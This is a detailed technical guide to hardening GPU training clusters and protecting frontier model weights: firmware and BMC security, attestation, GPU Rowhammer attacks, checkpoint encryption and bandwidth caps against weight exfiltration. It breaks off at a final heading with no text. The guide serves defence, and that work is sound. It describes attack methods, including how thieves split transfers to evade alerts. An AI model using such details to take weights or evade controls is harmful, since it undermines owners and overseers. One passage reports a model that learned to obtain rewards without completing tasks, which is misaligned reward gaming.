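On ordinary servers, cloud engineers rely on secure boot, in which each program in the start-up sequence checks the next one's signature before running it. The first check needs a hardware root of trust, usually a small chip or permanent code inside the processor, because an attacker could otherwise rewrite the program that does the checking. Regular patching then removes known flaws from the operating system. These measures still apply to the host in a GPU server, but the host's start-up firmware is only some of the firmware that engineers have to trust. A replacement network card brings its own firmware into the cluster, as does every other part that a technician installs.

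### What an eight-GPU server adds

A server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs might contain the following devices with firmware, though the numbers vary by manufacturer.

| Device | Number | What its firmware controls |
|---|---|---|
| Host start-up firmware (UEFI) | 1 | Which operating system starts, and whether secure boot is on |
| BMC | 2 (host and GPU board) | Power, reinstallation, and often updates to other devices |
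| GPU | 8 | Memory isolation, attestation and the running of jobs |
| NVLink switch | 4 | Traffic between the GPUs |
| Network card | 10 | RDMA and partition checks |
| PCIe switch | 4 | Connections between processors, GPUs and network cards |
| Solid-state drive | 10 | Storage and erasure |
| Power supply | 6 | Voltage and emergency shutdown |

That makes 45 devices in one server and 90,000 in a cluster of 2,000 servers. A GPU also contains several small processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100's security design, describes three of them: one that starts first and checks other firmware, one that manages the GPU's resources, and one that handles security tasks. The resource manager's firmware usually comes with the driver, which passes it to the GPU at start-up. A driver update can therefore change the GPU's firmware, which is easy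 to miss if different teams track drivers and firmware.

Petrie and Aarne explain that a device with secure boot runs only firmware its manufacturer has signed, and that rollback protection makes it refuse older versions. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators at SL5 to check signatures even when an attacker fully controls the host, because firmware implements all the other protections. A signature shows who made the firmware, but not whether it has flaws, and the operator usually can't read the code to find out. Petrie and Aarne add that someone with physical access can sometimes make a device accept unsigned firmware by disturbing its power supply. Some simpler parts, such as power supplies, may not check signatures, so a buyer should ask about each row of the table before signing the contract.

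### Keeping attackers away from the BMC

The BMC deserves attention before the GPUs because it can reinstall the host and often installs firmware on other devices. In June 2025, a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that the company AMI supplies to many server makers, became the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. It let an attacker who could reach the management interface bypass the login and take control of the server, install malware or permanently damage the hardware. AMI had released a fix in March, but each server maker had to build it into its own firmware before operators could install it.

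Operators can't shorten that delay, so they need to limit who can reach the BMCs in the meantime. The BMCs should have a separate network that researchers' machines can't reach. That network should also stop BMCs from contacting each other, or an attacker who controls one can try to break into the other 1,999. Each BMC needs its own password, and administrators should connect through a gateway that logs their sessions.

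Many servers also have an internal connection between the host and its BMC. An attacker could exploit the MegaRAC flaw through this connection too, bypassing any firewall on the management network. On bare metal, where the user has root, the engineer should turn the connection off. If the server maker's tools need it, the engineer can turn it on for maintenance and off again before the next user arrives.

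### The driver and the container toolkit

The GPU driver runs in the host's kernel, and every GPU job uses it. Gu and colleagues extracted 1,588 types of command from NVIDIA's development kit for the interface between the driver and the GPU's resource manager. An interface that large probably has further flaws. Containers offer little protection from them because all containers on a host share its kernel and driver. A virtual machine with its own driver gives better separation, which is one argument for using virtual machines when jobs from different projects have to share a host.

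NVIDIA's container toolkit has had more straightforward flaws. One let a malicious image reach the host's file system and from there take over the host. NVIDIA's first fix, in September 2024, was incomplete, so it released another in February 2025. In July 2025, it fixed a separate flaw, the environment-variable one that Nanos and colleagues tested for. Version 1.17.8 contains all of these fixes. The toolkit runs when a container starts, so an engineer can normally update it without stopping a running job.

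### How attestation works, step by step

The operator needs evidence that each device runs the firmware it's supposed to run. A compromised host could simply report the right version numbers. With attestation, the device itself signs a statement about its identity and firmware, and a separate program, the verifier, checks it. Gu and colleagues traced most of this process on the H100:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it. Software on the host can't read the key.
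2. At start-up, the GPU measures its firmware, which means computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each part. It combines the secret with some of these measurements to derive an attestation key, and the device key signs a certificate for that key.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the last one, because a compromised driver could supply a false copy, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.
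4. The verifier sends the GPU a random number as a challenge. The GPU has to include it in its answer, so an attacker can't replay an old report.
5. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 records, which contain hashes of firmware and settings. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks their signature and compares them with the report. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.
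7. If the GPU passes, the operator's own systems act on the result. A key service may release the key that decrypts a model, or the scheduler may admit the server to the cluster. A server that fails goes into quarantine.

In NVIDIA's design, the verifier runs in the virtual machine that uses the GPU. But a separate machine should decide whether a host can join a cluster, because a compromised host could approve itself. Gu and colleagues studied attestation with the GPU in its confidential-computing mode, so an operator who doesn't use that mode should ask the manufacturer which signed measurements are still available, perhaps through the BMC.

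The verifier also needs NVIDIA's online services, which a cluster that blocks outbound traffic can't reach. The operator can keep an internal copy of the reference values and, for certificate checks, allow one proxy to reach the service and cache recent responses. Without caching, a restart with 16,000 GPUs would produce tens of thousands of requests. The operator should also decide beforehand what happens when the service is down. Accepting responses up to a day old is probably reasonable, since otherwise an outage at NVIDIA would keep a 2,000-server job from starting.

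### What a pass does not prove

Firmware can pass attestation and still have known flaws. NVIDIA doesn't necessarily withdraw its reference values for an old version when a flaw in it becomes public, so the operator needs its own list of minimum versions. The verifier should reject anything older, even if every hash matches.

A GPU's report also covers only the GPU. The BMC, the network cards and the drives need their own checks, and some can't produce signed measurements. The report doesn't cover anything that happens after the measurement, either. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous verification with tamper-evident logs at SL5. Most clusters could manage a more modest version, checking at the start of every job.

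Physical access is harder to defend against. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked the protected environments built into Intel and AMD server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. The team extracted the key that an Intel server uses to prove it is genuine, even though Intel's attestation rated the server as fully up to date, and could then sign false attestation reports. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran programs without protection, and the checks still passed.

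In a security notice also called *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that its technology is still not meant to stop such physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the memory encryption they exploited. The remaining defences are to verify where a machine is and to accept reports only from listed processors in secure buildings. A company with its own data centre can keep such a list fairly easily by recording each processor and GPU on delivery, much as Oracle records its network cards. The verifier should also check that the processor and the GPU named in two matching reports are in the same server.

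A customer who rents machines has to trust the provider's guards and technicians. In October 2026, Anthropic added platform security and the physical security of data centres to its public goals because its own data centres and its use of bare metal are growing. The company gave no technical details.

### What GPU confidential computing protects

Confidential computing is meant to protect a program from the administrator of the machine it runs on. Intel and AMD processors support virtual machines whose memory the host can't read in plain form. NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with the H100, which sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and blocks the host from it. The protected virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Encrypted data then passes through an unprotected buffer.

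Gu and colleagues tested how well this works on a single H100 by reading the GPU's 16-megabyte register space from the host, as an attacker might. About 8 percent of the fields returned values in ordinary mode, but only 0.02 percent (1,042 fields) did in confidential mode. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of its registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the fields that were still readable were harmless.

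They then followed six kinds of data transfer. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands but leaves much of the information about them readable. An attacker on the host could see when commands run and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The signals that tell the driver that the GPU has finished erasing memory had no protection. The researchers couldn't check the most important transfers, those that carry model weights, because the NVIDIA software that handles them is closed, so buyers have to trust NVIDIA that these are secure. They reported no way to steal a model, and what they did find is worth much less to a thief than the weights.

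Confidential computing also has practical limits for training:

- The GPU's protection works only with a protected virtual machine, so bare-metal users can't have it. Anyone who breaks into that virtual machine gets past the GPU's protection too.
- It doesn't protect availability, since the host can always switch the machine off.
- Gu and colleagues' test system could protect only one GPU at a time. Later software supports several, but on the H100 it leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted.
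- The protected mode blocks other devices' direct access to GPU memory, which large training jobs depend on. Petrie and Aarne thought in 2025 that NVIDIA might have to change the design to make confidential training across many servers efficient.

NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for NVLink, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that its memory isolation and code verification still rely on the processor's protected environment. *TEE.fail* shows that a physical attack on the processor, which vendors exclude from their threat models, also weakens the assurances about the GPU. The SL5 draft calls for the accelerator to control its own memory isolation, so that even a fully compromised host can't override it. It cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the processor.

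Gu and colleagues also looked at a planned improvement that would let the GPU exchange data directly with protected memory over an encrypted PCIe connection. Linux gained initial support for it in February 2026. NVIDIA's driver notes then still listed only the older method, which uses a staging buffer, for both the H100 and Blackwell.

A program can leak data even if the hardware isolates it perfectly. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised host might combine several permitted operations in an order that sends data out. Operators could allow only approved sequences, or combine many operations into one larger program that they verify as a whole. Either would be difficult when researchers change their code every day, so confidential computing suits a stable inference service better than a research cluster.

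### Bit flips in GPU memory

An attacker can sometimes get around the GPU's access controls by changing bits in its memory, without finding a software flaw. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. If a program activates one row repeatedly in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and change bits there. Researchers have known of this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary server memory for more than a decade, and have studied it on GPUs since 2025.

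*GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. These were enough to damage the accuracy of a model in the same GPU's memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used such flips to change the tables that control which parts of the GPU's memory each program can use, which let an ordinary user's program read and write all of it. The researchers copied language-model weights and cryptographic keys from other programs, then gained root on the host.

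They succeeded even though the IOMMU, which restricts the parts of the host's memory a device can reach, was on. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* had recommended the IOMMU against two related attacks, and it does help against those. Most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs tested in the research on those two attacks were vulnerable, while cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory resisted.

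All these attacks targeted GPUs with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so the GPU can correct any single flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence. It reduces speed by up to 10 percent and uses about 6 percent of the memory on these cards, and *GPUBreach* mentions two cloud providers that leave it off by default.

In September 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC isn't enough. Its method caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation models, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. With that many flips, some land too close together for ECC to correct. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack crashed the GPU about once an hour. Recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes, so the attack could keep the GPU out of use for up to a quarter of the time. Even with ECC on, the attack also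 let an ordinary program gain higher privileges, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after an error that ECC detects but can't correct, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data during that time.

None of these experiments broke into a training accelerator such as the H100, which uses a different type of memory called HBM. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100 with HBM, and *GPUBreach* notes that nobody had demonstrated the attack on such server GPUs. However, the earlier A100 test may have been too weak to find any flips, since the 2026 method produced about 7,000 times as many per gigabyte on the A6000 as the 2025 one. NVIDIA's Rowhammer notice suggests that several GPU generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected.

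For now, the risk is greatest on development and inference clusters that use cheaper GDDR6 cards. Operators of these clusters should turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, because each makes an attack harder, and should keep valuable weights off any card that runs untrusted code. GPUs count the errors they correct, so an alert on a sudden rise will catch failing memory and some attacks. Some customers can't turn on ECC themselves. *GPUThor* reports that the three GPU models rented for its research didn't offer the option, so customers should ask about it before choosing a provider.

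### Testing accelerators on delivery

The SL5 draft requires operators to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to check that the security features work as specified. It names three properties, which an engineer could test as follows:

| Property | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The host can't read protected memory | Turn on the confidential mode, put a known pattern in GPU memory and search for it from the host as root | The pattern doesn't appear |
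| Attestation gives valid proof | Request a report with a fresh challenge, then submit the same report again with a different one | The verifier accepts the first and rejects the repeat |
| The device rejects unsigned firmware | Change one byte in a firmware image and try to install it, on a card the team can afford to lose | The card refuses the image and still starts |

A card may also accept an old firmware version with known flaws, so it's worth trying to install one of those too.

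The draft does not specify the sample size. If 1 percent of a delivery is faulty, the probability that a random sample of *n* devices contains no faulty ones is about 0.99ⁿ, so the operator needs to sample 299 devices for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That works for a design error or a bad batch. But if someone has tampered with ten accelerators out of 16,000, the same sample has only about a 17 percent chance of including any. The operator should therefore run attestation on every device and keep the slower tests for the sample. For critical hardware, Thiergart and colleagues also recommend physical inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical testing.

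A buyer that finds a missing feature at this stage can do little about it, because hardware security takes years to develop. The draft urges companies to talk to chip makers before the chip makers finish a design, but only the largest customers have much influence over the design.

### Returning a bare-metal server to a clean state

A user with root can leave something behind in any device that stores settings or accepts new firmware, and reinstalling the operating system removes none of it. Cloud providers publish little about how they clean servers between customers. The signed network-card firmware and locked settings that Oracle uses cover part of the job. A fuller procedure could run in this order:

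1. Remove the server from the old user's network partitions, cancel its credentials and move it to an isolated provisioning network.
2. Check the BMC, since the later steps depend on it. Reinstall its firmware, delete unknown accounts and change its password.
3. Cut the power completely for a minute. A normal restart leaves some devices running with their old state.
4. Start a small, signed cleaning system over the network, and never from the server's own drives.
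5. Reinstall the firmware on every device that allows it, even where the version number looks right, because a compromised device may report a false one.
6. Reset the stored settings. These include the boot order and secure-boot keys, the GPU's ECC and confidential-computing modes, and the network card's identifiers and management firewall.
7. Erase the drives, the security chip that holds the host's keys, and any storage on the network cards. Overwrite the GPU memory and read it back.
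8. Run attestation on the GPUs and the host, and compare everything else with the approved list.
9. Run a short hardware test, lock the settings and return the server to the pool.

A server that fails any step goes to quarantine, and a person decides what to do with it. To test the procedure, an engineer can act as the previous user and leave harmless traces, such as a file on a drive, an extra BMC account, a changed network-card setting and a pattern in GPU memory. The procedure should remove all of them. The first test will probably reveal a device that the procedure doesn't cover.

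The whole procedure may take an hour or two, which is too long to repeat between experiments by the same team. Frequent reinstallation also wears out flash memory and occasionally breaks a device. A company can reserve the full procedure for servers that move between customers, projects or levels of sensitivity. Between a team's own jobs, erasing the drives and GPU memory is usually enough.

### Updating firmware when jobs run for weeks

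Suppose a cluster has 2,000 servers in a six-week training job and 40 spares. The engineer could update the spares, swap them into the job at a restart, and then update the 40 servers they replaced. If each round takes a day, the whole cluster needs 50 days, which is longer than the job. At half an hour per restart, the swaps would also interrupt training for 25 hours in total, so one planned stop to update all the servers loses less training time.

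Preparation starts about two weeks earlier. The engineer updates two test servers, then the 40 spares, and runs a small copy of the real training job on the spares for a week, looking for slowdowns of even 1 or 2 percent. This trial is especially important for devices with rollback protection, which may refuse to go back to the old version. The verifier has to accept both versions during the change, with an end date for the old one. The stop could then follow this timetable:

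| Hours into the stop | Step |
|---|---|
| 0:00 to 0:45 | Drain: the job saves a checkpoint and stops, the spares confirm that the checkpoint loads, and the scheduler blocks new work |
| 0:45 to 1:45 | Update the first 100 servers and restart them with a full power cut; continue only if no more than two fail |
| 1:45 to 4:45 | Update the other 1,900 in three groups, so that they don't all draw start-up power at once |
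| 4:45 to 5:30 | Verify: run attestation, then check versions, settings and network partitions |
| 5:30 to 9:30 | Burn in: run the GPUs, memory and networks at full load, then reset the GPUs and read their error counts |
| 9:30 to 10:00 | Readmit: replace failed servers with spares and restart the job from its checkpoint |

The limit of two failures comes from the number of spares. If more than 2 percent of the 2,000 servers fail, 40 spares won't be enough to restart the job at full size. The GPU reset after the burn-in lets NVIDIA's GPUs replace any faulty rows of memory with spare ones, which they do only when they reset.

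Stopping the run to update the firmware takes 160,000 accelerator-hours, or about 1 percent of a six-week run. Most updates can wait until the run ends. In the meantime, servers that break down can return to service with the new firmware if the trial showed that the old and new versions work together.

Fixing an urgent flaw may not require a full stop either. Many servers can update their BMC while the host keeps running, though the engineer should confirm on a spare that this doesn't restart the host or disturb the fans. Often the update can wait until the next planned stop if the engineer blocks access to the vulnerable interface. GPU firmware and drivers are harder to update during a job because the job has to release the GPU first.

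### What changes on TPUs and Trainium

Google and Amazon design these chips and mainly rent them out through their own clouds, so the provider maintains the firmware and BMCs and cleans the servers between customers. The chips don't use NVIDIA's container toolkit, so its flaws don't affect them, but the customer still has to keep the provider's driver and libraries up to date.

The customer also loses most ways to check this. NVIDIA's certificates and reference values don't apply, and a cloud's attestation for a virtual machine may cover only the machine's own software, not the accelerator's firmware. The customer can't test a rented chip by trying to install altered firmware on it, so it has to ask the provider which devices verify signatures, what the signed reports cover, how accelerator memory is cleared between customers and how much notice the provider gives before maintenance. A large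 customer may be able to get the answers and an independent audit written into the contract. A company that installs such chips in its own building should settle before delivery who holds the firmware images and who may install them, because the chip's designer will probably still control the signing keys.

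## Protecting checkpoints and limiting how fast weights can leave

Trustworthy servers protect a model only while it stays on them. A training job saves a new copy of the model to shared storage every hour or so, other programs convert and move the copies, and some copies remain for years after the run ends. An engineer can encrypt the copies, limit how many exist and cap how fast data leaves the site. How well each measure works depends on the size of the files.

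### The size of a checkpoint

Consider a model with one trillion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 2 TB. A checkpoint for resuming training is much larger because the optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how far to adjust each weight, keeps numbers of its own. A common arrangement looks like this:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total |
|---|---|---|
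| Weight used in the calculations | 2 | 2 TB |
| More precise copy of the weight | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of recent adjustments | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of their squares | 4 | 4 TB |
| Whole checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |

Writing 14 TB in one minute takes about 233 GB/s. If 2,000 hosts share the work evenly, each writes 7 GB at 117 MB/s, and one processor core can easily encrypt data at that rate.

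A single encryption gateway, which many cloud engineers would consider first, is too slow. Each checkpoint would take 19 minutes over a 100 Gbit/s link. If 16,000 accelerators wait for it, every save wastes about 5,000 accelerator-hours, compared with about 270 for a one-minute save. Many jobs avoid the wait by copying the checkpoint to host memory and writing it from there while training continues. But if a host fails during those 19 minutes, the job still has to go back to the previous checkpoint. Every frontier model would also pass through this one machine in readable form.

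Scanning files for sensitive or malicious content as they pass also works poorly for checkpoints. A scanner that reads 1 GB/s needs almost four hours for one checkpoint, and weights contain no names, card numbers or other patterns it could recognise. The storage system can check with little overhead which job wrote a file, where it was written, and its format and size. Content scanning makes more sense for models that arrive from outside, because there are fewer of them and they can be held until the scan finishes.

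### Where the copies go

A checkpoint usually passes through several kinds of memory and storage, including a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage servers so that thousands of hosts can write at once. The table shows a reasonable arrangement for a frontier model.

| Place | Who can read it | Encryption and key | How long it stays | What people forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
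| Accelerator memory | The job, and root on the host | Usually none | Until the job ends | Clearing the memory before the next job |
| Host memory | The job, and root on the host | Usually none | Minutes, until the write finishes | Crash dumps and swap files |
| Local disk | Root, and anyone who gets the disk later | The host encrypts; key service holds the key | Until the checkpoint is safely in shared storage | Failed disks |
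| Parallel file system | Hosts that mount it, and storage administrators | The host encrypts before writing; key service holds the key | A day to two weeks | Snapshots, and debugging copies in team folders |
| Object store | Accounts that its policy allows | As above, plus the store's own encryption | As long as someone needs the model | Old versions, and replicas in other regions |
| Inference site | The inference service, root on its hosts, and perhaps a partner's staff | Separate key for each site | Until the model retires | Converted and quantised versions |

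The parallel file system is often the weakest of these. By default, many network file systems accept whatever user ID the host supplies, and someone with root on a bare-metal host can supply any ID. File permissions then don't protect one project's files from another project's users. The storage team can let each project's hosts mount only that project's directory, or require each user to authenticate with a protocol such as Kerberos.

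The main danger to the object store is a stolen credential. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes three controls that make a stolen credential less useful. Cloud policies prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved network location, even with valid credentials. Privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour.

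### Encrypting on the host and keeping the key elsewhere

The storage system's own encryption doesn't stop an attacker who controls that system, so for frontier models the host should encrypt each file before sending it. This could work as follows:

1. The job proves its identity to the key service and requests a data key for the next checkpoint. The service keeps its master keys in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them.
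2. The service returns the data key in plain form and in "wrapped" form, which means encrypted with a master key.
3. Each host derives its own key from the data key and its number in the job. If two hosts used the same key and the same counter, an attacker could learn something about both files.
4. The hosts encrypt and write their files. One of them stores the wrapped key next to the files, and all of them erase the plain key.
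5. To load the checkpoint, a program sends the wrapped key to the service. The service checks the program's identity and perhaps its hardware's attestation, then returns the plain key.

The job can't save if the key service is down, so it should request the next key right after each save. This gives the service's engineers about an hour to fix an outage.

Destroying a key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies in backups. However, a backup of the files also contains the wrapped key, so the engineer has to destroy the master key that wrapped it. Checkpoints that expire at different times therefore need different master keys.

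Different people should run the storage and the key service, and neither group should have access to the other's system. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise important operations on weights, including at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They suggest enforcing this by splitting a secret so that neither person holds all of it. They also want accelerators to keep keys where the host can't reach them, so that weights stay encrypted until they are inside the chip. On an ordinary server today, the key and the weights pass through host memory, where root can read them.

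### Storage traffic over RDMA

Storage systems often use RDMA too, which exposes them to the same weaknesses as the back-end network. *NeVerMore*, Taranov and colleagues' 2022 study of packet injection, examined NVMe over Fabrics, a storage protocol that makes a solid-state drive in another machine look like a local one.

The researchers carried out seven attacks on the protocol, using its two most popular implementations, one of which is part of the Linux kernel. An ordinary user who shared a network card with the storage software could read and change blocks on the remote drive by inserting requests into the software's connection. File permissions didn't help because the drive received what looked like valid requests from the legitimate host, and the protocol's new authentication feature didn't help either. In another attack, a user disconnected the drive and then used up the network card's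 resources so that it couldn't reconnect.

Shared development servers are the most exposed, because large training jobs run on dedicated hosts. The study is now four years old, so an engineer would have to test current products to find out how much has changed. The researchers proposed authenticating each storage request in the application. Encrypting checkpoints on the host doesn't prevent the disconnections, but it also limits the damage, because the attacker reads only encrypted data and the loader rejects any altered block.

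### How many copies to keep

A job that saves every hour for six weeks produces 1,008 checkpoints, which add up to 14 petabytes. Keeping them all for long is too expensive, but deleting all except the latest is a mistake. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model had learned to obtain rewards without completing its tasks. The company could resume training only because it had kept an earlier checkpoint.

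| Checkpoints to keep | For how long | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, complete | 1 day | 24 | 336 TB |
| Daily, complete | 14 days | 14 | 196 TB |
| Weekly, weights only | The whole run | 6 | 12 TB |

This schedule keeps at most 44 copies and about 4 percent of the data, and the researchers can still go back two weeks. The storage system should delete the other copies automatically, because most will stay if a researcher has to remember to delete them.

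Retention rules usually miss the copies that other programs make. An inference server may need the weights in a different format or split across a different number of accelerators. Engineers also quantise models, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. At four bits per weight, the model shrinks from 2 TB to 500 GB and often works nearly as well. A thief would probably prefer this smaller copy, but it may sit in a team folder under a name that nobody on the security team recognises.

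RAND identifies at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised copy of an older model.

A conversion service can keep such copies under control. Researchers request a format, and the service reads the original under its own identity, encrypts the copy, and gives it the original's label and expiry date. It also records which checkpoint each copy came from, so that anyone retiring a model can find all its versions. For debugging, researchers can have a folder inside the boundary that deletes everything after seven days. The security team should disable or encrypt crash dumps on hosts that handle frontier weights, because a dump of host memory may contain part of a checkpoint.

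Failed disks need a procedure too, because nobody can erase a drive that no longer responds, and the manufacturer often wants it back under the warranty. A drive from a parallel file system contains only fragments of each checkpoint, but inference servers often keep the full weights on a local disk so they can restart quickly. Buyers can usually pay to keep failed drives and destroy them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes secure destruction of media and a restricted list of storage locations among its controls.

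The security of model copies at a partner's site depends on the partner's staff and procedures. Anthropic says third parties hosting its models must have equivalent controls, including separation from other customers, protection against insiders, audit logs, integrity checks and approval for access to deployed models.

### Detecting changes to a checkpoint

A saboteur who changes a few weights in a stored checkpoint may alter the model's behaviour without causing an error. Encryption with an integrity check exposes changes made by anyone who doesn't have the key. It doesn't stop a program allowed to read the checkpoint from changing it and encrypting it again, so the training job should also sign each checkpoint it saves.

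Each host computes a hash of its own file. The job collects the hashes in a manifest, a file that also records each file's name and size, the model, the training step, the previous checkpoint and the container image that produced it. A signing service checks the job's identity and signs the manifest. For 2,000 files, the 32-byte hashes take up 64 kilobytes. One core can hash roughly a gigabyte a second, so hosts working in parallel finish in about seven seconds, while a single server would need almost four hours.

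Before using the weights, the loader checks the signature and all the hashes. It should hash the data it has read into memory, because an attacker could change the file between a check and a second read. It also needs to know which model and training step to expect. Otherwise an attacker could substitute an older checkpoint with a valid signature.

A signature shows which job wrote the checkpoint and that nobody has changed it since. If a saboteur altered the training code or data, the damaged model also gets a valid signature. Investigators can still use the record of the container image and the previous checkpoint to trace where a problem began.

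### File formats that can run code

Python programs often save data with pickle, a format that contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. These instructions can call almost any function, so opening a pickle file can run code written by whoever made it. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, has long saved models this way. Someone who can replace a checkpoint can therefore run code with the job's permissions on every host that loads it.

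Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loader by default accepts only numbers and a short list of approved types. Older versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw let a crafted file run code anyway. Plenty of research code turns the restriction off because an old checkpoint won't load otherwise. Searching the company's code for that setting takes minutes and will probably find several examples.

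Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem. Each file contains a short header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. Loading the file doesn't run any code stored in it, although the loader could still have an ordinary bug.

Changing the format of the weights isn't enough, because loading the other files in a checkpoint or model can still run code. A training checkpoint also contains the optimiser's settings, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator, and programs often save these with pickle. Some formats store the weights safely but use pickle for the index that lists the files. A model downloaded from the internet may also include Python code, which Hugging Face's library runs if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option.

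The team can convert an outside model on a machine with no network access and no credentials. The machine opens the original, writes a safetensors file and a plain text settings file, and then erases itself. Only these two files enter the cluster. If the model needs its own code, someone has to review that code as they would any other software.

### How long a bandwidth cap delays a thief

Encryption doesn't protect the weights if an attacker controls a host that is allowed to decrypt them. A bandwidth cap still works, because it limits how fast anyone can send data out of the site. Ryan Greenblatt described the idea in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The defense depends on the weights being large, and he noted that upload limits are relatively simple to enforce.

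The time to remove a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection:

| Cap on outgoing traffic | 2 TB (two bytes per weight) | 500 GB (four bits per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

Attackers may be able to compress weights to fewer than four bits each. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that weights can be compressed to much less than their stored size, so a cap on outbound data needs a safety margin. The paper also recommends limiting transfers between internal systems, which would make it harder to move the weights to a less protected machine before sending them out.

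A cap on outbound traffic gives the security team time to detect and stop a theft, so how strict it must be depends on how fast the team responds. If the team needs two days and wants a fivefold margin, the smallest useful copy of the weights should take ten days to leave. For a 500 GB copy, that means a cap of about 4.6 Mbit/s, or 50 GB a day.

The cap should apply to total volume as well as speed. Many monitoring tools raise an alert when a single transfer is too large, and attackers know this. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017) lists several groups that split stolen files into pieces, including one that kept each piece under a megabyte. An alert at 1 GB would miss any number of 900 MB transfers, but a weekly total would include them all. Caps often allow short bursts above the limit. The engineer should keep this allowance tiny compared with the model, because if a site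 lets unused bandwidth accumulate for a week, a thief could use it all at once.

All exits have to share one limit, since ten exits capped at 10 Mbit/s each allow 100 Mbit/s in total. People tend to remember the internet connection and forget the management network, backup system, log collector and rented storage service. A simple test is to send a 10 GB file of random numbers through each exit. This should take a little over two hours at 10 Mbit/s, so if the file arrives in a minute, that exit has no cap.

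### Anthropic's caps since 2025

Anthropic announced its first limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 new security controls, and the company singled them out as less conventional than the rest. It called the limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them over time, until a thief would find it very hard to remove a model before someone noticed.

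Anthropic said the work helped immediately because the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved detection. It also saw the limits as preparation for moving weights to networks without outside connections, if that becomes necessary. It acknowledged that it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them.

In February 2026, Anthropic said more modestly that the limits made the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". Its protections at the time were not designed to stop insiders with access to the weights.

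Anthropic has not published the limits themselves, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details of current protections so as not to help attackers. That is understandable, but without the limits, outsiders can't use the table above to calculate whether stealing a model would take an hour or a month.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues include the cap in the design of the whole site. Their draft builds on a widely used catalogue of controls from the US standards institute NIST. This first version covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They want AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

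The design consists of areas inside one another:

- The outermost layer is a set of "Red Zones", rooms with controlled entrances and shielding against radio leaks. Nobody may be inside one alone.
- The SL5 network runs only within Red Zones and has no connection to outside networks. It can span several sites through encrypted links. Researchers work here, and AI models run experiments here in confined environments.
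- Weight enclaves are isolated parts of this network, and only they hold protected weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings take place inside them.
- Data from outside waits in a separate staging area until it has passed screening for malicious content.

Only tested and signed code may run inside an enclave. Interactive programming is forbidden, so a researcher who wants to try an idea on the weights has to submit finished code. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

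Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits the outgoing data rate. A company sets the limit according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects. Software can't raise the limit, so it holds even if an attacker controls every computer inside the enclave and nobody has noticed. Thiergart and colleagues also call for monitoring and regular tests that try to get data out, but treat the hardware limit as the last line of defence.

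Limiting how fast data can leave protects the weights only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. This is more plausible for an SL5 site than for a commercial service, because an SL5 network has no public users. The main intended case is a company whose models do AI research internally, where a report on an experiment is tiny compared with the weights.

### When legitimate traffic is as large as the model

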